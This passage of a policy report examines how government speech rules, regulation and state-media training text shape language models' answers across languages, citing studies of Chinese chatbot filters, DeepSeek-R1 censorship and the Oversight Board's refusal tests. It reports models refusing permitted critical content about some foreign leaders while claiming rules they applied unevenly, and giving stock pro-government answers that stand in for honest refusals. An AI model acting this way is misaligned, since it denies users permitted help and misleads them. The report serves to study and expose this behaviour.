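*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, called it a good sign that there were any commitments at all and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, objected that child safety, national security and loss of control had come up throughout the summit but were missing from the official outcome. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) welcomed the language commitment as the first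 of its kind but feared it could become a box-ticking exercise. They want detailed results published regularly and testers who are independent of the companies. Companies that give researchers special access usually decide who gets it, which limits how independent the testing can be.

India's commercial importance may do more than the pledge to encourage testing in Indian languages. Anthropic disclosed around the time of the summit that India had become its second-largest market, and it is working with Indian organisations on tests suited to local needs. Yet its September system card reports knowledge results in ten Indian languages and harm results only in Hindi. The large market seems to have encouraged Anthropic to check that its model is useful in Bengali and Tamil before publishing whether it is safe in them. A knowledge test in those languages already existed, though, so convenience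 may explain part of the difference.

### Rules in Europe, South Korea and India

Other governments' AI rules steer safety work towards their own languages less directly than China's do. In its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, the EU asks developers of the most advanced models to assess four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. These are general harms, defined by the damage they could do. Anthropic lists the code among the rules its compliance framework covers, but only two of its seven test languages, English and French, are among the EU's 24 official languages. If European regulation were directing Anthropic's work towards European users, its test results should include German, Italian or Polish.

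South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and to manage the risks of very large models. Unlike China's rules, it does not list political content that models must withhold. Anthropic tests its models in Korean, but this is weak evidence of the law's influence, because South Korea is also a valuable market and Korean has its own script.

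India has favoured voluntary frameworks over prescriptive rules. It is also one of the clearer cases of a company changing an AI product for a particular market. In February 2024, an Indian minister accused Google of breaking the law after its Gemini chatbot gave a critical answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. The following month, ahead of India's general election, Google announced that it would limit which election questions Gemini answered there. Users who asked a restricted question got a stock reply pointing them to Google Search, which suggests that Google changed the service rather than the model's weights.

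Google had announced in December 2023, before the minister complained, that it planned to limit answers about elections, and it applied similar limits in other countries. The case shows how quickly a company can change what its service does in one country, but it doesn't show that a regulator caused the change or that Google retrained Gemini for India.

### The American proposal on ideological distortion

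The United States has taken a different approach, which could penalise companies that follow local rules without disclosing it. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement. The FTC (2026) argues that a company may be deceiving consumers if it distorts its system's answers to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives. Its main example is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which it thinks pressures companies to alter what their models produce.

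*FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains the FTC's reasoning. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters. In the FTC's view, AI companies have led people to expect answers that serve the user's purposes as accurately as the technology allows. A company that secretly steers its model towards another purpose violates that expectation, even if it does so to comply with state law. Ordinary mistakes caused by technical limits don't count as deception.

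This argument depends on what users expect, not the language they write in, so it would presumably protect an American who writes in Spanish or Chinese. It might also apply to Chinese models. A chatbot that withholds help with Chinese politics from Americans without telling them why fits the FTC's description at least as well as one adjusted to avoid discrimination in Colorado. An American company that changed its model everywhere to satisfy one foreign government could face the same complaint from American users.

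The proposal would still allow a company to vary its model by market if it told users. Arnold & Porter think a line in the terms of service would not be enough, because the disclosure has to change what people expect. They are unsure whether a general statement that answers comply with applicable law would be enough. A Chinese company might therefore have to state near the chat window that its model follows Chinese content rules. Few companies would want to do that, so some might instead loosen the restrictions for American users.

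The effect on general harms is harder to predict. Arnold & Porter expect companies to object that terms such as "accuracy" and "objectivity" are undefined and hard to apply to systems that must also be safe. Most users presumably expect a chatbot to refuse to help build a bomb, so ordinary refusals should be defensible. But a company gains nothing under this theory by testing refusals in more languages.

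A related executive order may influence developers more. It bars federal agencies from buying models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", which gives companies that sell to the government a commercial reason to adjust how their models handle political subjects. Agencies work mostly in English, so companies will probably focus these adjustments on English.

*Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, argues that the FTC overlooked foreign governments. State media publish a lot of free material, so AI systems draw on them heavily. FDD wants companies to tell users when an answer relies on sources controlled by an adversarial state. Such labels might help people who ask an American model about China in Chinese, where official accounts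 make up more of the available text. They would not help when a model refuses to answer, because a refusal cites no sources.

The FTC appears not to have adopted a final statement by early December 2026, and no court has yet tested its theory that federal law overrides conflicting state rules.

### Whether protection should differ by market

Supporters of local training point out that the same answer can do more harm in one place than in another. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an answer that would be low-risk elsewhere could give an attacker real help in a country with few controls on access to biological materials. Ordinary needs also differ between countries. Tuberculosis is far more common in India than in most Western countries, so Bhatia and colleagues warn that a health test translated from English may leave out the symptoms an Indian user is worried about.

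Laws also differ for reasons that many people accept. Germany bans Holocaust denial and the United States doesn't, and a company that adapts its service to each country respects the choices of two democracies. On this view, a single worldwide standard would probably be written in English and would mostly impose its writers' preferences on other countries.

For a 2024 study, researchers at the AI company Cohere had speakers of eight languages write harmful prompts and label each harm as global, meaning people almost anywhere would recognise it, or local, meaning it depended on a particular culture or history. Global harms are roughly what this report calls general harms. Local harms overlap only partly with regulator-specified content, since a government may also ban criticism that harms nobody.

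The other side wants a minimum level of protection from general harms in every language. Someone seeking help with weapons or cyberattacks can translate a request into whichever language works best, so the risk from a determined attacker depends on the model's highest harmful-response rate in any usable language, not its average across languages. The Forum therefore recommends that tests of deliberate attacks cover more languages than ordinary use would justify.

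That reasoning doesn't extend to self-harm. A suicidal teenager in Kano will write in Hausa because they speak it, and weak self-harm safeguards in Hausa put nobody in California at risk. The argument for a minimum standard here is fairness, since a company that accepts Hausa speakers as users owes them the basic protection it gives everyone else. Companies have less reason of their own to provide that protection, so rules or public reporting could make the most difference here.

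The two sides' goals are mostly compatible. A floor sets the minimum protection a user should get from general harms, and a developer can add local training on top of it. Teaching a model about tuberculosis in India, or about insults between Nigerian groups, doesn't require weaker safeguards against fraud anywhere. A workable floor would need a separate pass mark for each language and a limit on over-refusal.

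A real conflict arises when a government wants something the floor rules out. For example, Anthropic treats helping to profile dissidents and activists as harmful and tests whether its model will do it, but some governments would consider the task ordinary police work. A local rule can also make a model withhold help that people need, such as advice on their legal rights after an arrest. Supporters of a floor would have to say that general harms take priority over local law in such cases, and a company that agreed might have to leave the market.

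Money is the other source of conflict, because a company that spends its safety budget on one government's list has less left for everyone else. Because of how refusals transfer between languages, extending basic protection from English to Portuguese should be much cheaper than extending it to Yoruba or Tajik. Basic protection is therefore most expensive where users have the least spending power, and voluntary promises are weakest there too. The New Delhi commitments could help by funding test sets in those languages, but a signatory can still decide that a failure it finds is too expensive to fix.

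## How one country's speech rules reach users elsewhere

Speech rules can affect people outside the country that made them. A developer may train its government's restrictions into a model that anyone can download. A model may also refuse to criticise a leader because that leader's country punishes criticism, even if the user lives somewhere else. And a government that controls its press shapes much of the text in its language, and developers around the world train models on that text.

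Researchers have found that restrictions survive in downloaded Chinese models, though other developers can weaken them. They have also found that several American models are much less willing to criticise governments that punish criticism than other governments, but nobody has established why. State media can influence a model even if no developer chose to include it, because it is collected in bulk with the rest of the training text.

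### Filters that stay with the service

In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues examined the filters around five Chinese chatbots. They worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to write 80 sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. In March 2025 they asked each chatbot every question five times through its website and recorded the data sent between the service and the browser. This data showed whether a filter had blocked the question or removed the answer after the model wrote it.

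In one test, Qwen was asked who leads China and wrote an answer naming Xi Jinping, but a filter hid the answer and the user saw only a content warning.

The table shows how many of the 80 questions each service blocked at least once:

| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 |
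| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The team chose questions likely to trigger blocking, so we can learn little about ordinary use from these figures. The figures also exclude refusals by the models themselves. Doubao's filters blocked the least, but a later version of Doubao refused most of the political requests in Liu and colleagues' experiment. A company whose model refuses many requests may need less filtering.

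Most of the services blocked nearly as many questions in English as in Chinese, but often not the same ones. Qwen's filter stopped two English questions about disputed territory that the service usually answered in Chinese. The filters that checked questions were very consistent, and in four services they stopped the same questions in all five runs. The filters that checked answers were much less consistent, probably because a model words its answer differently each time. They removed answers to 349 questions at least once, counting each service and language separately, but to only 29 of those every time.

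These filters also applied to people outside China. In further tests from public networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, four of the services blocked the same questions in all three places. China's Interim Measures cover services for the public in mainland China, so the companies could have dropped the filters for users abroad. They may have found it cheaper or safer to run one system for everyone.

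Filters can also affect foreign businesses that buy access to a Chinese company's model. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned errors for sensitive prompts sent through OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to models on many companies' servers. Qwen's website returned the same type of error when its filter blocked a question in Ablove's study.

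### Restrictions that come with the weights

A business that runs a downloaded model on its own machines avoids these filters, but not restrictions in the model's weights. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released for download in January 2025. They collected about 10,000 English prompts on Chinese politics that R1 censored, after discarding any that three American models treated as harmful. R1 withheld answers on such subjects even when people ran it on their own machines.

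In 97% of these cases, R1 skipped the reasoning it normally writes out first and gave a stock answer in favour of the Chinese government's position, rather than openly refusing.

The team then translated the prompts. R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. The English rate was 100% because the team had kept only prompts that R1 censored in English, so the comparison may overstate how strict R1 is in English. A Chinese regulator has little reason to test a model in Farsi, so the Farsi result suggests that political restrictions can carry over between languages, as refusals to help with general harms do. However, DeepSeek has not disclosed which languages it used to train these restrictions.

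R1's restrictions mostly disappeared from the six smaller models that DeepSeek made by distillation, which here meant training them on R1's answers. Each censored no more than 0.3% of the same prompts. The most likely reason is that the 800,000 training examples contained few answers about Chinese politics. A small number of censored answers can be enough to pass on the restrictions. When Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary examples, the model they trained censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It also became more restrictive on other Chinese political topics.

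Other reports disagree about how easily developers can remove the restrictions. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A model distilled from it said the evidence showed that the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". But *Guided Intelligence*, a report from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official framing. The findings may differ because distillation can put a Chinese model's skills into another company's weights, whereas a developer that adapts the Chinese model itself starts with weights that already contain the restrictions.

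Perplexity's attempt to remove R1's censorship shows how hard it is to confirm that a restriction is gone. The company retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts in several languages, covering about 300 censored topics. The retrained model, R1 1776, censored none of Naseh's English prompts, but in the test reported by TechCrunch, it still refused many political requests in Chinese. The retraining was multilingual, so a lack of non-English examples is a weaker explanation for those refusals than it first appeared.

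Refusals also came back when Perplexity compressed a smaller version of the model by storing its numbers less precisely, which companies often do to make models cheaper to run. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) compared the full-precision model with a compressed copy and found ten groups of topics that only the compressed copy refused. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's public interface used the compressed one. The retraining had apparently suppressed the refusals without removing them, and customers got a more restricted model than the one Perplexity had tested.

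### The official line in answers about other countries

Chinese models sometimes repeat their government's positions even when a question has nothing to do with China. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan, on topics ranging from food to human rights. An AI grader judged how far material about China had displaced the answer. Asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 gave one sentence about Australia and then turned to China's peaceful development under the Communist Party.

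The table shows how often China displaced a substantial part of the answer on the ten most sensitive topics:

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |
| Average | 24% | 59% |

The topic of a question affected the answers much more than the country it concerned. When asked in English about the political opposition in various countries, Kimi shifted the subject to China 69% of the time, whether or not the country was friendly to Beijing. Questions about food, geography and education caused few problems, except when they concerned Taiwan. Qwen's answer to a question about Taiwanese cuisine began with an assertion that Taiwan is part of China.

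Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models are far more willing to help with political activity abroad than in China. This can be consistent with the CEIAS result, despite the apparent conflict, because their study counted refusals and deflections while the CEIAS test counted official rhetoric. For example, a model can help organise a petition in Canada and still answer a question about Canadian human rights with a slogan about non-interference.

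CEIAS attributes the spillover to China's AI rules. That is plausible for Kimi and DeepSeek, but Qwen and GLM come from companies under the same rules, and both diverted far less in English. The test included no models from outside China, so it can't show how much of the increase in Mandarin comes from Chinese-language text. The researcher asked each question only once in each language. OpenRouter forwards requests to hosts that may add their own instructions, so the results also don't show whether the behaviour comes from the weights.

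### American products built on Chinese models

These restrictions matter more as foreign companies adopt Chinese models. Two US House committees investigated this adoption in 2026 and named Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as examples. The companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and inventory, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). None of the three immediately answered a request for comment.

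IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Airbnb runs its own customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. This keeps Alibaba's filters out of the product, but any restrictions in the weights remain unless Airbnb's changes removed them.

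Most of these tasks have nothing to do with politics. A customer who wants a refund is unlikely to notice a model's restrictions on discussing Tiananmen. The risk is greater in products that summarise news, help with homework or describe places. A travel assistant, for example, could plausibly give an answer like Qwen's about Taiwanese food.

Users may also have no way of knowing that a Chinese model is involved. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee warn that companies can adapt a model, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. The policy journal Just Security points out that no one can recall weights that others have already downloaded. Those copies would keep their restrictions even if China relaxed its rules.

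### Refusals to criticise foreign leaders

American models also treat some countries as more sensitive than others, which Chinese weights can't explain. Liu and colleagues found this for requests about China, and an earlier study had found it for several other countries. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six companies. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. Meta funds it through a trust but had no role in the study, which included one Meta model.

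The Board compared five countries that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five places that have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place, it named four targets, such as the leader, the leader's office, a ruling party and the government as a whole. Seven prompts about each target, repeated five times with each model, yielded 13,524 usable answers.

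In March 2026, the Board sent all the prompts in English from an internet address in Australia to American cloud services, with the cloud companies' optional filters switched off. None of the ten places' laws applied to the user. The results describe the underlying models more than any finished chatbot.

Two of the prompts asked for critical material, either a protest flyer or a satirical limerick. The models refused 34% of these requests for the restrictive countries and 14% for the permissive ones. The Board counted flattering or neutral material as a refusal, so the figures include some deflection. They vary greatly by model:

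| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive countries | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% | 43 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% | 26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Average of all ten | 14% | 34% | 20 |

(The average also includes Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, whose rates the Board gives only in a chart.)

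Each percentage is based on about 200 answers to only 40 different requests. The size of the overall effect is also uncertain because there were so few countries. The Board estimates that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive countries, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8 to 27. The published figures also contain at least one contradiction. A separate breakdown shows Gemini 3 Flash refusing a quarter of the requests about Taiwan, but according to the text it refused none.

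### Law, caution or training text

Some models cited foreign law when refusing requests. Gemini 3 Pro declined to make a flyer against Thailand's king on the grounds that it could not violate laws against insulting the monarchy. DeepSeek-V3 mentioned Saudi law, and Llama 4 Maverick warned that criticising leaders could be illegal in China. Companies might encourage this unintentionally. All six tell their users not to break local laws, and a model trained to respect such a policy could apply Thai law to someone in Brisbane.

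But the Oversight Board cautions that models' stated reasons for refusing are unreliable, and other results don't fit well with the idea that models defer to local law. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick produced every flyer the Board requested against Turkey's president, although the Board had chosen Turkey because it enforces its laws against such criticism. Taiwan doesn't enforce such laws, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, above one of the restrictive countries. Most models also refused flyers more often than limericks, though a law against insulting a king would apply to both.

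A general reluctance to attack named leaders explains even less. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes claimed to follow a rule of this kind, but it applied the rule unevenly:

| Target of the protest flyer | Refusals in five attempts |
|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, Mohammed bin Salman, King Vajiralongkorn | 5 each |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Lai Ching-te | 4 each |
| Shigeru Ishiba | 2 |
| Gabriel Boric | 1 |
| Donald Trump, King Charles III | 0 each |

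Caution about the user's safety fits the results better. A flyer can bring people onto the street, and protesters in the restrictive countries risk arrest. The Board also asked the models whether there were good reasons to join a protest. When models answered no for a restrictive country, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for the permissive places. This caution would be reasonable for a user in Bangkok, but the models had no evidence that the user was there.

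Training text could produce the same behaviour without any safety policy. Much of what people write about criticising the Thai king concerns arrests and prison sentences, so a model may learn to associate the subject with danger. That would also help explain the results for Taiwan, where the danger comes from the dispute with China rather than from local law. But Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused nothing, though they presumably learned from similar text. A company-wide legal policy is also an unlikely explanation, because Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash come from the same company but behaved differently. Differences in post-training probably determine whether a model acts on such associations.

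The Board draws no conclusion about the cause. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Board member Suzor suggests that companies may have failed to check for the problem rather than chosen to censor. The choice of countries limits what the study can show, because the five with enforced speech laws are also among the more repressive. Including democracies that enforce insult laws could help separate the effect of the law from a model's general associations with a country.

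The developers have offered no explanation. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) reports that several companies did not immediately reply to the Associated Press's questions about the study. Osmonbekov reports that Meta declined to comment to Fortune, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond. If a company has an undisclosed policy of following foreign speech laws, the Federal Trade Commission's proposal might apply to it.

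The Board wants companies to publish government requests that affect their models and to tell users when a legal restriction has influenced an answer. It points out that social media companies often block a post only in the country where it is illegal. An AI company could do the same with a filter that checks the user's location, but it can't limit a refusal trained into the model's weights to one country.

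### State media in the training text

A government can also influence foreign models without regulating them. Waight, Yang and colleagues published six linked studies of this in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026). In CulturaX, a large public collection of training text, about 3.1 million of the Chinese documents, or 1.64%, closely matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. The commercial models they tested completed distinctive phrases from this material 3% to 10% of the time, which suggests that it was in their training data.

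To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the team continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model, on state-coordinated media, with no post-training. After only 6,400 documents, the model's answers in Chinese about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the training had no effect. Osmonbekov reports that after 64,000 documents, the model described China as democratic, whereas the original had called it an autocracy.

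The change carried over to other languages and was greatest in those with similar writing systems. But the experiment may overstate the effect in commercial models. The team chose Llama 2 because it had been trained on little or no Chinese state media, and the new documents came at the end of its training, where they may have more influence than the same text mixed in with the rest of the training data.

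The team couldn't retrain commercial models, so it compared their answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine people who didn't know which answer was which rated the Chinese one as more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of pairs. These tests used models from before 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The team repeated the comparison with nine newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, for a companion web page called *Model Audit*. The Chinese answers from all nine models were still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than the English ones.

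DeepSeek V4 Pro showed a small gap between the languages, with the Chinese answer more favourable to the government in 59% of comparisons. Its English answers were already strongly favourable, so the small gap doesn't indicate balance. The language of the question seems to matter a good deal for an American model, while DeepSeek's newest model supports the government in both languages. Training for the regulator could explain the difference, but so could a larger amount of state media in DeepSeek's training data, since the influence of that media can spread from Chinese to English.

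The last study covered 37 other countries, each with one dominant language that few other countries share. In countries with a less free press, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the country's own language than in English. The answers differed little between languages in countries with a free press, and the English answer was sometimes slightly more favourable. The companion page *Cross-National Audit* describes about 135 prompts per country in each language and extends the test to newer models. It leaves out prompts that a model refused in either language, which removed a third of the prompts for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

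This is a correlation, as the team acknowledges. Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much text they produce and how people write about their leaders. A model that writes a language poorly might also give blander answers, which a grader could mistake for favourable ones. The Llama experiment makes state media a credible cause, but it tested only Chinese media.

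Given these results, a difference in tone between languages is weak evidence that developers adjust their models to suit regulators. An American company that has never dealt with the Cyberspace Administration of China can end up with a model that is more favorable to Beijing in Chinese, without anyone at the company intending it. The Chinese state still has influence, but through its control of the press rather than its rules for AI, and that influence reaches Chinese speakers in Toronto or Kuala Lumpur as easily as those in Shanghai.

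Waight and colleagues found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots this way, though they expect some to try. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI responded to the Associated Press about the study. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a machine learning specialist at Esade Business School who did not take part in the study, told Tang that developers could test their models in more languages and avoid treating thousands of copies of one official story as independent sources. Removing the copies would reduce the state's share of the text, but it would not add the criticism that censors kept people from publishing.
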